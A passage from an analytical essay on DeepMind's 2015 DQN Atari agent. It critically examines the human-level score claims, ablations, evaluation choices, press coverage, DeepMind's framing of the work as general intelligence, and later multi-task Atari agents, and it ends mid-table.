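| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Zaxxon | 33 | 9,173 | 4,977 | 54% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
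| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The largest percentages can be misleading. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only about 1,000 points more than random play, so the percentage has a tiny denominator. DQN's raw score was about two and a half times the tester's, not 25 times. Such outliers also distort the mean, which was 241% across the 49 games, with Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout accounting for almost half of it. The median, 93.5% (Fishing Derby), is a better summary.

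In Breakout, the margin does reflect better play. The agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced along the top and destroyed bricks by itself. The network's estimate of future reward began to rise before this happened, from about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 when the ball was about to break through. After the breakthrough, it passed 23.

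Some of DQN's failures also had a clear pattern. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, for example, mainly because random moves almost never reach the game's first reward.

The agent passed the 75% mark on four of the five games used to choose its settings, all except Seaquest. The team may therefore have partly fitted its method to the test, but the agent also passed the mark on 25 of the other 44 games, more than half.

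Another worry is that DeepMind trained only one agent per game. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) pointed out that this made the results hard to reproduce, and that independent re-evaluations had already produced different results. Training time was probably a reason. Nair and colleagues reported that training took 12 to 14 days per game on a graphics processor, so training one agent for each of the 49 games took more than a year and a half of processor time.

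*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) describes a faster DQN that plays eight copies of the game at once and otherwise follows the 2015 procedure closely. It took nine hours per game on a desktop computer. It reached 75% of the human score on 33 games, compared with 29 in 2015, so the earlier count was not a fluke. Only six games crossed the 75% threshold: Amidar, Asterix, Bank Heist, Double Dunk and River Raid moved above it, and Space Invaders fell from 121% to 65%.

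The scores for individual games are much less reliable, so I would not base an argument on DQN's exact score in any one of them. Star Gunner dropped from 598% to 126% in the new run, while Frostbite rose from 6% to 60%. The parallel play may account for some of these changes, but the new run also trained only one agent per game, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### What the parts contributed

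To find out which components mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained versions of the agent with experience replay switched on or off and with or without the target network. They used five games and a fifth of the full training, tried three learning rates for each version, and reported the highest average score. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University, reproduces the figures:

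| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made a bigger difference than the target network in every game except Seaquest. Without replay, the agent barely learned Breakout, where random play scores 1.7. Adding the target network to replay raised the Breakout score by only about a third, but more than tripled the Seaquest score. Using both gave the best score in all five games.

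These scores come from short training runs, so they mostly show how well each version learns early on. They also differ from the main results because Mnih and colleagues did not stop these games after five minutes. Enduro therefore reaches 1,006 here but only 302 in the main experiment.

In another comparison on five games, Mnih and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping replay and the target network. This also lowered the scores. But a linear layer that works directly on pixels is a weak baseline, because the earlier linear agents used hand-designed features. Liang and colleagues ran a more interesting test, described at the end of this section.

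### Who was the human?

The term "human-level" suggests a comparison with people who are good at these games. The tester was a professional, but had only about two hours of practice on each one. A world-record holder, or someone who had spent years on Ms. Pac-Man, would score far higher. But DeepMind's baseline was much tougher than the one it replaced. The tester scored about 130 times as much at Seaquest as the beginner in Bellemare and colleagues' benchmark, and 11 times as much at Zaxxon.

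The larger problem is that "the human" is a moving target. The expert in the 2013 paper scored more than twice as much at Space Invaders as the tester did in 2015. Researchers still use the 2015 scale, but not always with the 2015 numbers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its human scores to Mnih and colleagues, yet several of them differ from those in the *Nature* paper. This is how DQN's 2015 scores look against the different humans:

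| Game | DQN against the 2015 tester | Other human score | DQN against that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,707% | 12.1 (2026 list) | 598% |
| Space Invaders | 121% | 3,690 (2013 expert) | 52% |
| Q*bert | 78% | 18,900 (2013 expert) | 56% |
| Seaquest | 26% | 42,055 (2026 list) | 12% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13% | 6,952 (2026 list) | 30% |

The change does not always lower DQN's percentage. On Ms. Pac-Man, the newer human score is less than half the old one, so DQN's percentage more than doubles. But DQN's results on Space Invaders and Q*bert both counted as human-level in 2015, and neither would against the expert from 2013. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, since the 2013 paper reports medians and mentions no time limit for the human. Still, the percentage is a rough measure, because it can halve with a different human player.

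DeepMind also had to choose a threshold for "comparable", and it chose 75% of the tester's score. If two people practised the same game for two hours, one could easily score 25% less than the other. Requiring the agent to match the tester lowers the count from 29 games to 23, just under half, while a 50% threshold raises it to 37. The agent did well on a large share of the games under any of these rules, but whether that share is "more than half" depends on the threshold.

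DQN could also be labelled human-level at games it lost. At Ice Hockey, the tester won by an average of 0.9 goals and DQN lost by 1.6, yet DQN's 79% counts as human-level. At Tennis, DQN did much better than the tester but still lost by about 2 points, while the tester lost by about 9.

The five-minute limit rewards fast scoring over staying alive, since a person who would survive for half an hour by playing carefully gets no credit for doing so. It can also lower the agent's scores, as the uncapped Enduro results show. It is hard to tell from the 2015 results whether the limit favoured DQN overall, but a later DeepMind test gives some idea.

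### Starting from positions that people reached

Nair and colleagues took 100 random positions from a professional's play in each game and had DQN carry on from there. The agent did not get any of the points that the person had already scored. They also raised the limit from five minutes to 30, including the time the person had taken to reach the position. DQN did much worse on this test:

| | Standard test | From human positions |
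|---|---|---|
| Games above 100% | 23 | 14 |
| Games at 75% or more | 29 | 19 |
| Games at 50% or more | 37 | 24 |
| Games below 10% | 5 | 16 |
| Median score | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Mean score | 241% | 122% |

By DeepMind's own definition, DQN was at human level in 19 of the 49 games. In seven games it did worse than random play from the same positions. The scale did not work for Video Pinball, DQN's best game in the standard test, because in this test the human scored less than random play.

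The test changes the starting position and the time limit together, and the raw scores help to separate them:

| Game | Human, standard | Human, new test | DQN, standard | DQN, new test | DQN's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 14,961 | 6,846 | 8,672 | 120% → 57% |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 40,426 | 5,286 | 2,794 | 26% → 6% |
| Zaxxon | 9,173 | 8,443 | 4,977 | 831 | 54% → 4% |
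| Tutankham | 168 | 138 | 187 | 32 | 112% → 16% |
| Breakout | 32 | 28 | 401 | 304 | 1,327% → 1,149% |

In Beam Rider, DQN's own score went up, but its percentage halved because the human used the extra time much better. The five-minute limit had therefore made DQN look stronger relative to the human. In Zaxxon and Tutankham, the human's score barely moved or fell slightly while DQN's collapsed, which the extra time can't explain. More likely, DQN was in situations it had rarely or never reached in its own play and had not learned to handle. Seaquest shows both effects.

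One reply is that this was a weakness of a particular agent, and that later versions quickly reduced it. Nair and colleagues trained Gorila, a version of DQN in which 100 copies of the agent played in parallel. Starting from the human positions, it reached 75% on 25 games. They suggested that it coped better because it had seen many more situations during training. On the same test, van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN had a median of 88.4%, compared with 47.5% for the original. Extra tuning raised the median to 116.7%, although the tuned agent made far fewer random moves during the test, which probably helped its score.

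These are real improvements, and they came within a year. They also mean that the *Nature* paper's headline result came from the easier of two reasonable tests. I would give the harder test more weight in judging a claim about matching people, since a person who has learned a game can usually take over from someone else partway through.

### Could the agent have memorised its moves?

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same moves from the same start always produce the same game. In principle, a program could score well by finding one good sequence of moves and repeating it without looking at the screen. HyperNEAT's strategies came close to this. If DQN had done the same, its scores would be very weak evidence of its ability to play.

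DeepMind took two precautions to ensure that DQN couldn't succeed by replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The agent began each test game by doing nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, and it made 5% of its moves at random, which is more than 200 random moves in a five-minute game.

But an agent could still rely heavily on familiarity without following a script. Thirty idle steps at the start of a game push it only slightly off its usual route, and it can often get back. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave this concern as a reason for testing from human positions, and the collapse at Zaxxon and Tutankham fits it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Machado and colleagues, later recommended a stronger remedy, in which the emulator sometimes ignores the new action and repeats the previous one, so the agent has to cope with surprises throughout training and testing.

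Mnih and colleagues, however, found some evidence that what the network had learned carried over to play that was not its own. They fed the Space Invaders network screens from both a person's play and its own, then used a technique called t-SNE to draw a map that places situations close together when the network represents them in similar ways. The human's and the agent's situations formed similar structures and overlapped in places. The scores are consistent with their conclusion for this game, since DQN still scored 99% at Space Invaders when it started from human positions. It also scored 91% at Fishing Derby and 1,149% at Breakout. How well the learning carries over seems to differ from game to game, and a map for one game can't show whether it does so in the other 48.

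### Simpler features and slower search

Liang and colleagues doubted that DQN's success meant the network had discovered insightful features for each game, or that nothing simpler would have worked. They noted that the network's structure, including its sliding filters and stack of four pictures, already contains some useful assumptions about Atari games. The size of the filters, for example, suits the small objects in early video games. They asked how far a linear method could get if they built the same assumptions into its features by hand.

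Liang and colleagues divided the screen into 224 tiles and used simple yes-or-no features that recorded whether each of 128 colours appeared in each tile. Earlier agents had also used pairs of these features, but always tied to fixed places on the screen. Liang and colleagues kept only the relative position of each pair, so a feature might mean "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel" anywhere on the screen. This gave about 6.9 million features.

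The change greatly improved on the earlier linear agents. The new agent's average score was higher than those of all four original feature sets in 41 of 53 games. At Pong, the earlier agents had lost by about 19 points, and the new one won by about 5. At Freeway, it scored 31.0, slightly more than DQN's 30.3. It still scored far below DQN in some other games, such as Breakout, with 13.5 against DQN's 401. Liang and colleagues then added features for movement and a better way of detecting objects, and reported that the final set was competitive with DQN across the benchmark.

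Liang and colleagues also complained that Mnih and colleagues had compared DQN with agents trained on far less data. The original linear agents played 5,000 games of up to five minutes each, or 17 days at most, while DQN had 38 days for each game. So some of DQN's lead in the 43 games came from extra training. Liang and colleagues also objected, fairly, that DQN used game-specific information that was not standard on this benchmark. Mnih and colleagues made a similar fair objection to the earlier agents, which treated colours separately and removed backgrounds.

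After this result, I think we can no longer safely say that high scores on Atari require a deep network that learns its own features for each game. Liang and colleagues suggested that the general form of those features may often matter more than the specific ones. But they had studied DQN's design and worked out by hand what made it effective, whereas DQN learned its features from the score, and nobody had to redesign them for the next game. DQN still has a significant advantage if the goal is one method that can be applied to many problems, including problems whose visual patterns nobody has analysed.

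A very different kind of rival had been around since 2012: the search program in Bellemare and colleagues' benchmark, which tries out moves in the emulator instead of learning. Its scores under that benchmark's rules make a useful comparison with DQN's:

| Game | DQN, 2015 | Search using the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 290,700 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 22,610 |
| Boxing | 72 | 100 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 5,132 |
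| H.E.R.O. | 19,950 | 12,860 |

Search scored far higher than DQN at Asterix and Zaxxon, comfortably higher at Boxing, about the same at Seaquest and lower at H.E.R.O. At Asterix it got almost 50 times as many points as DQN and 34 times as many as the human tester, so a score near 100% on the human scale can be far from the best possible play.

Search has a great advantage, though, because it can test moves on a perfect copy of the game before choosing one. It is also so slow that five minutes of play take more than half a day. DQN has to act in real time from the screen images alone, and it needs no simulator after training. That makes it closer to how a person plays, and to what an agent would have to do in a setting that nobody can simulate.

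## How were the results presented as a step toward general intelligence?

DeepMind described its Atari work in more ambitious terms as the audience grew. The workshop paper of December 2013 was about learning to act from pixels. Five months later Demis Hassabis gave a talk called "General Artificial Intelligence", and in February 2015 he told reporters the agent showed that general-purpose machines were possible. He and his colleagues were also open about what the agent could not do, and most reporters included these limits in their coverage.

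### From a workshop paper to a sale

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues made a fairly narrow claim, that theirs was the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from raw images through reinforcement learning. Their goal was "a single neural network agent" that could learn as many of the Atari games as possible. They did not mention general intelligence in the abstract or the introduction.

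Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. Millicosm's *Book Review* retells the biography's account of the Atari work. DeepMind's researchers managed a few of the easier games, then needed an expert in reinforcement learning to get further. They found David Silver, an old friend of Hassabis who had worked at his failed video game studio. In December 2013, a crowd at the field's largest conference watched the program play Breakout. DeepMind's paper covered seven games, and on three of them DQN scored less than a fifth as much as the human player, so the reviewer is too generous in writing that this completed the Atari challenge.

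DeepMind was also short of money. Salaries in the field were rising fast, and Peter Thiel, an early investor, could not or would not provide enough. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, boasted about the company to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, and Google won the bidding war that followed. Hassabis negotiated for an oversight committee as well as the price.

Google confirmed the purchase in late January 2014, about seven weeks after the workshop, but would not discuss the price. The reports at the time varied widely:

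- Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014), a Reuters story, repeated a figure of $400 million from the news site Re/code.
- *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), from the agency AFP, gave a range of $400 million to $500 million.
- Collins (2014), in *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million*, found reports from $400 million to over $600 million.

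Later accounts often give the sale price as £400 million. That was $650 million at the time of the sale, according to Climateer Investing's *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a repost of an MIT Technology Review profile. The lowest early figure was $400 million, so some of the variation may come from confusing pounds with dollars.

It is hard to say how much of the price Google paid was for the Atari work, because Google was also buying a team of researchers, and DeepMind's one-page website already advertised "general-purpose learning algorithms". But when Page explained the purchase in public, he talked about the games.

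### On stage in 2014

In *Where's Google going next?*, an interview at the TED conference in March, Page (2014) showed a video of the agent playing Boxing, where it had learned to pin its opponent down. He said the "same program" had learned all of the games "with superhuman performance", and asked the audience to imagine that kind of intelligence working on their schedules. In the results published by then, DQN had beaten the human on only three games. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so "same program" accurately describes only the learning procedure.

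In May, Hassabis spoke at University College London. The abstract for Hassabis (2014), *General Artificial Intelligence*, credits the DeepMind team with "high profile breakthroughs towards general AI".

Hassabis's best-known talk that year was at a technology conference, and a smartphone clip of it spread online. The neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the talk in Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games*. Hassabis showed the agent playing Breakout at several stages of training. At first it only occasionally hit the ball. After an hour it returned the ball often, and after two hours it was better than most people. After four hours it had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall, and the experts in the audience applauded.

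A before-and-after video is persuasive because viewers can follow it without knowing what a human-normalized score is, but it leaves out the comparisons that would test the claim. In a lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) showed one of Space Invaders and told the audience that after a day of training the agent played better than any human can. DQN's published score on the game was slightly above the human tester's and only about half that of the expert DeepMind used in 2013.

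### What DeepMind claimed in February 2015

The *Nature* paper contains the most careful version of the claim. Mnih and colleagues used "general" to describe the research programme when they wrote of "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". They claimed that DQN itself could learn "to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks", which readers could check against the scores for 49 games.

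On Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) applied the word "general" to the agent itself. In *From Pixels to Actions*, they called the work "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" that could be trained all the way from pixels to actions. They hoped such algorithms would help scientists make sense of data in climate science, medicine and genomics. They also suggested that people might one day ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The Atari experiments provide no evidence about a task like that, which has no screen of moving objects and no score.

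Hassabis made the strongest claims at the press conference. Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, quotes him as saying that the ultimate goal was "smart, general purpose machines", that the demonstration "shows that this is possible", and that it was "a first baby step". Borenstein (2015), in the Associated Press story *HAL wins*, quotes him calling the program "the first rung of the ladder".

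"Baby step" is the boldest of these phrases, though it sounds the most modest. By calling the work a step or a rung, Hassabis implied that the same method, taken further, would lead to general-purpose machines. The scores weren't evidence either way. He described some of the later steps, starting with games from the 1990s and then the strategy games StarCraft and Civilization. He also thought that a program that mastered driving in Grand Theft Auto could be useful in self-driving cars.

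He also told reporters that DQN could not carry what it learned from one situation to another, which even toddlers can do, and that it did not grasp abstract concepts. Volodymyr Mnih explained that the agent begins by pressing keys at random and works out what leads to high scores, an approach that fails in some games. Choi, in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, quotes both this explanation and a much broader claim from Koray Kavukcuoglu, another lead author, that the system could generalize to any problem involving a sequence of decisions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Kavukcuoglu meant only that the method can be applied to any such problem, not that it will work.

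### The tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout tunnel did more than any score to persuade the public. A player normally has to return the ball after nearly every brick, but a ball sent through a tunnel at the side of the wall breaks many bricks without touching the paddle. Nobody had programmed this trick into the agent, and according to Jacobson, the team had not thought of it.

Hassabis repeatedly contrasted DQN with Deep Blue. He told Choi that programmers and grandmasters had put their chess knowledge into Deep Blue, which played without learning anything. With a system that learns, he argued, the designers "don't have to know the solution themselves". His best example was the tunnel strategy in Breakout. A general agent would have to work this way, because its designers cannot know in advance the solution to every problem it will face.

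In one sentence of the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues wrote that DQN could discover "a relatively long-term strategy" in certain games, and gave the tunnel in Breakout as the example, calling it the optimal strategy for that game. In the next sentence they warned that games demanding longer-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge for every existing agent. Kumaran and Hassabis made a stronger claim in the blog post, describing "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" that reached the maximum attainable score. The agent may have reached that score in its best games, but its average in the main test was 401, less than the 432 points for clearing a single wall.

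The tunnel also required less foresight than it seems to. Random play can easily start one, and every brick the agent removes while digging earns a point. Because DeepMind clipped the rewards, a brick at the edge was worth as much as any other during training, so the agent gives up little or nothing by digging. Once the ball breaks through, the points come quickly, and the Bellman updates can pass their value back to the moves that opened the gap. The paper's modest description of the strategy as "relatively long-term" therefore seems about right.

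Reporters asked whether this was creativity, and Hassabis said it was not. He called it "figuring out something that already existed in the world", and said a creative program would invent its own game. The researchers also enjoyed a Seaquest strategy they had never considered. But DQN reached only 26% of the tester's level at Seaquest, so a surprising strategy is not necessarily a good one.

### Comparisons with the brain

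Hassabis and his colleagues compared DQN to the brain in three ways. Its convolutional network loosely imitates the visual cortex, where each cell responds to a small patch of the scene. Its reinforcement learning uses the same kind of error signal that experiments on monkeys in the 1990s had found in neurons that release dopamine, which signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Its experience replay resembles activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which reactivates recent experiences at high speed during rest.

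Hassabis had linked replay in the brain to AI well before DQN. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in 1843 magazine, describes a lecture he gave in 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind. He said that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should build systems that do something similar. The comparison was therefore more than publicity added after DQN, although replay already existed as a programming technique before the lecture.

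One purpose of the comparisons with the brain was to suggest that DeepMind was taking the right approach to general intelligence. Hassabis told reporters that the human brain is the only example of intelligence we have, and that reinforcement learning certainly works because humans and animals use it. At Oxford he went further, saying that solving all the problems of reinforcement learning would be "sufficient" for general human-level intelligence, because brains learn this way. That doesn't follow, since brains do many other things as well, and one of them could be essential.

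Hassabis's doctoral research suggests one thing DQN lacked. He studied people with damage to the hippocampus and found that they struggled to imagine new experiences as well as to remember old ones. According to tianpan.co, a blog that summarizes Mallaby's book, Hassabis treated this as a design principle and concluded that general intelligence needs an internal model of the world in which to simulate possible futures. DQN replays stored experiences, an idea DeepMind borrowed from the hippocampus, but it has no such model because it never predicts what the next screen will look like.

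The other purpose was to contribute to neuroscience. *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience* (Gibney, 2015), the news story that accompanied the paper in *Nature*, quotes Hassabis describing the games as "a very clean test bed" for ideas about intelligence and decision-making. This use of the comparison is more defensible, because a program can show that a learning mechanism works even if nobody knows whether brains use it.

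DeepMind's researchers again used firmer wording outside the paper. Mnih and colleagues wrote that the hippocampus "may support" a process like experience replay, and noted that hippocampal replay favours important events while DQN samples at random. Kumaran and Hassabis described replay on the blog as "a process physically realized" in the hippocampus. At Oxford, Hassabis said the agent did not even know that neighbouring pixels are correlated, although Mnih and colleagues had chosen a convolutional network partly because it exploits that correlation.

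### How other scientists responded

Scientists outside DeepMind were enthusiastic that week. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, told Gibney that combining the method with deep learning was "a big deal". He compared games to the fruit flies biologists study, because both are simple enough to test theories on. Nathan Sprague, a machine learning scientist at James Madison University who had built his own version of the algorithm, found it "surprising and pretty impressive" that one system could learn several games without tweaking.

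Sprague thought the technique might let robots solve problems by interacting with their surroundings. He considered AI largely irrelevant to neuroscience at the level of anatomical connections between neurons, but thought it could offer insight into the principles by which brains compute.

Borenstein also quoted Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, and Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University. Thrun called the work very impressive and "just the beginning". Brunskill said that learning without customization "brings us closer to having general purpose agents". She came closest to endorsing DeepMind's larger claim, though her reason was the range of tasks that one method could learn. In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, Toby Walsh (2015), an AI researcher in Australia, was struck that the program started with no knowledge of bats, balls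 or lasers.

In these short comments to journalists, the scientists mostly praised the method, and none of them called DQN itself a general intelligence. In his article a few months later, Koch called such programs "zombies" that act without feeling, and wondered whether they might be humanity's last invention, a worry that writers on AI risk shared. Hassabis had told Choi that technology anyone needed to worry about was "many many decades away".

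### What the press got wrong

The press made several factual errors, and most of them made the agent look better than it was:

| Source | What readers were told | What DeepMind found |
|---|---|---|
| Gibney | DQN could beat a professional in more than half the games | It reached 75% of the tester's level in 29 games and beat the tester in 23 |
| Borenstein | DQN did better than humans in 29 of 49 games | The same |
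| Borenstein | It did 26 times better at Video Pinball | Its score was about two and a half times the tester's |
| Gibney | It spent several hours on each game | It had about 38 days of play per game |
| Scientific American | It used "selective" memory replay | It drew its memories at random |

The first mistake, saying that the agent beat the human tester in more than half the games, is easy to make because "comparable to a human" and "more than half the games" appear in the same sentence of the paper's results. It matters because the agent beat the tester in slightly fewer than half. Reporters could have avoided it, since Jacobson and Choi both gave the 75% threshold correctly and IBTimes UK reported 23 wins. But IBTimes UK also wrongly called DQN the first AI program able to learn tasks independently. TD-Gammon had taught itself backgammon more than twenty years earlier.

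The confusion over training time is probably related to DeepMind's talks. Choi reported about two weeks of training per game on a single desktop computer. The computer therefore played the 38 days of game time at nearly three times normal speed, and at that rate the four hours before the Breakout tunnel would contain about eleven hours of play. Hassabis's "four hours" may well have been true of one game in one demonstration, but the published results took about 900 hours of play per game, compared with about two hours of practice for the human tester.

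## Was it one agent that played many games, or one method applied many times?

DeepMind applied one method 49 times. Mnih and colleagues explain in the *Nature* paper that they trained a separate network on each game. The networks had the same design, learning algorithm and settings, but they shared no weights, so nothing the Pong network learned about paddles and balls reached the Breakout network. Many of the networks could not have switched games, because the number of outputs depended on the joystick actions each game allowed.

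Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, a later DeepMind paper, wrote of agents like this that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". A learning procedure that people can train separately on many tasks is a general method. A general agent is one trained system that can do many tasks, or use what it learned in one for another. The word "general" can therefore mean at least four things, and DQN clearly had only one of them:

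| What "general" could mean | DQN in 2015 |
|---|---|
| One method can learn many tasks | Yes, for Atari games: it reached 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 |
| One network can hold many tasks at once | No, each network played one game |
| Learning one task speeds up the next | No, every network started from random weights |
| A trained network can handle a task it has never seen | DeepMind did not test this |

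Gibney pointed out in *Nature*'s news story that, unlike a person, the system was no better at the next game after mastering one. This followed from starting each network with random weights, not from an experiment. The remark does not settle whether features learned in one game would have helped in another, which researchers tested later that year.

### What DeepMind built in

A general method should work on a new task without anyone redesigning it, so it matters how much DeepMind built in beforehand. Mnih and colleagues listed four pieces of prior knowledge:

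- The input consists of images, which is why they used a convolutional network.
- The agent receives the game's score.
- It has the number of actions the game allows, but not what each one does.
- It receives the number of lives left, in games that count them.

A human player has all of this information too. But the list leaves out some choices that suit Atari games, such as holding each action for four frames, merging frames to remove flicker, and clipping rewards. DeepMind made these choices once for all 49 games, so they don't contradict the claim that one method learned them all. They do limit how well the claim applies beyond Atari, since reward clipping, for example, would not suit every task.

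The team chose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, through an informal search on five of the 49 games, because a systematic search would have taken too much computing. DQN still reached the 75% mark on 25 of the other 44. A stricter count would also leave out Enduro and Q*bert, because DeepMind had already seen how the 2013 agent did on them. DQN reached the mark on 23 of the remaining 42 games, or more than half.

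In 2013, Mnih and colleagues claimed to have used the same architecture and hyperparameters for every game. This was not strictly true, because they shortened the frame skip in Space Invaders to keep the lasers visible. They disclosed this small change, but a general method should not need a person to notice a problem in one game and correct it.

### The case for calling it general

DeepMind's best reply is that using one fixed method for 49 tasks was new and was the kind of generality researchers had asked for. When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, they described a longstanding goal of "general competency" without tailoring to each domain. They proposed competence across Atari games as an achievable step toward that goal, and thought this step would take new technological breakthroughs. Within three years, DQN went a long way toward competence across Atari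 games.

The reply also fits Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The agent in *Universal Intelligence* bases each action on everything that has happened so far, and so does a learning program, whose history includes its training. On this reading, the agent is the whole learning program rather than the finished Breakout network, and DeepMind ran the same program in all 49 games. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the most intelligent agent under the definition is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which eventually performs as well as possible wherever a general agent can. AIXI would also start every environment with no experience of it, so the definition does not require one trained network that can do everything.

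Legg and Hutter wrote that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. DQN falls between the two. A trained network may fail when the game changes, but people can rerun the learning program on the new version without rewriting it.

However, Legg and Hutter also cared about speed. They wrote that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions could eventually work. Their formula counts rewards from the first action, so a slow learner loses the rewards it could have earned while learning. The definition therefore supports DeepMind's decision to aim for one method that works widely, but DQN would score lower under it for needing 38 days of play to learn each game.

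### Why one network struggled to learn several games

In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) of the University of Toronto trained a single DQN on eight games, switching between them. The network tended to do reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, and made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own final layers, while sharing only the convolutional layers, hardly helped.

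DeepMind also had trouble training one network on several games. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained one DQN on Freeway, Pong and Q*bert together, and it reached 83.5% of the scores of three separate DQNs. In preliminary experiments, a DQN trained on ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

The network was probably large enough. Rusu and colleagues trained smaller networks to copy single-game DQNs, and one with a quarter of the weights scored 108% as much as the originals across ten games. Another, with 4% of the weights, scored 84%. One game therefore needs only a small part of DQN's 1.7 million weights. Rusu and colleagues suspected three other causes: the policies for different games interfered with each other, the rewards came on different scales, and learning Q-values was already unstable with one game.

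Hessel and colleagues explain why clipping rewards does not solve the problem of scale. Clipping makes every reward the same size, but some games give rewards far more often than others. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the average return is about 100 times the average reward per decision. A game that gives a point every 10 decisions has an average return of about 10, while one that gives a point every 300 decisions, or 20 seconds, averages about a third. Larger returns tend to produce larger errors and larger changes to the weights, so the first game influences the network much more. DQN limits the effect of very large errors, which reduces this imbalance but does not remove it.

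The imbalance also changes during training, because the agent's returns grow as it improves at a game, and the network then shifts even further toward that game. Choosing a fixed scale for each game in advance can't correct for this.

### Learning from expert networks

In November 2015 both teams published a way around the problem. They trained a separate expert DQN on each game, then trained one new student network to copy all the experts. The student does not have to work out Q-values from rewards, so its targets do not depend on its own changing estimates.

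Copying the experts' Q-values directly works badly, partly because their scales differ. Both teams instead turned each expert's Q-values into probabilities for the actions:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ), summed over every available action a′

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. If an expert values "left" at 2.1 and "right" at 2.0, the student learns to choose "left" about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost every time at 0.01. Rusu and colleagues used 0.01 because the best action in an Atari game is often valued only slightly above the others. In Breakout, a student that copied the Q-values reached 34% of its expert's score, while one that copied these probabilities reached 95%.

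Parisotto and colleagues trained a student with the same network design as a single expert on eight games. Rusu and colleagues trained a student four times the size of a DQN on ten games, which is still well under half the combined size of ten DQNs. On average, their student reached 89.3% of its experts' scores. Five games appear in both experiments:

| Game | Actor-Mimic student, % of expert | Policy distillation student, % of expert |
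|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 127% | 71% |
| Enduro | 109% | 129% |
| Pong | 78% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 155% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 32% |

The two teams got very different results at Seaquest. Parisotto and colleagues thought their student did badly because a weak expert is hard to copy, but DeepMind's student beat its DQN expert, which was also weak at the game. The experiments used different temperatures, network sizes and starting positions, so it is hard to know the reason for the difference. The percentages are also relative to DQN scores, not human scores. The DeepMind student's 89% at Ms. Pac-Man is therefore not impressive, since DQN reached only 13% of the human tester's score.

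The clearest evidence comes from DeepMind's three-game test, which trained the same network design in two ways. A student network that learned from experts, each trained on one game, reached 116.9% of their scores, while a network that learned directly from the games reached 83.5%. One network could therefore play several games at the experts' level, but only after people had trained an expert for each. The ten-game student also learned from about 34,000 hours of play, or almost four years.

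In 2018 Hessel and colleagues trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once, without the experts. They used IMPALA, a DeepMind system in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send their experience to one learner. They added PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues had proposed in 2016 as a replacement for clipping. PopArt tracks the average and spread of the returns in each game and rescales the updates so that every game has a similar influence on the network.

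IMPALA alone reached a median of 59.7% of the human score, and with PopArt it reached 110.7%. When trained on unclipped scores, IMPALA fell to 0.3%, while the version with PopArt still reached 107%. These results strongly suggest that differences in scale had caused much of the interference. The network also had to identify each game from the screen. This was a general agent in the sense that one network could perform many tasks, and it came almost five years after DeepMind's first Atari paper.

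### Does learning some games help with the next?

Parisotto and colleagues also tested whether a network that already played some games would learn a new one faster. They trained a large student on 13 games, then used its weights as the starting point for a DQN on seven other games. They tried two versions of the student. One copied only the experts' choices of action, and the other also learned to predict the activity of the units just before the experts' outputs. These are the scores after 5 million frames on the new game:

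| New game | Random starting weights | Student that copied actions | Student that also copied features |
|---|---|---|---|
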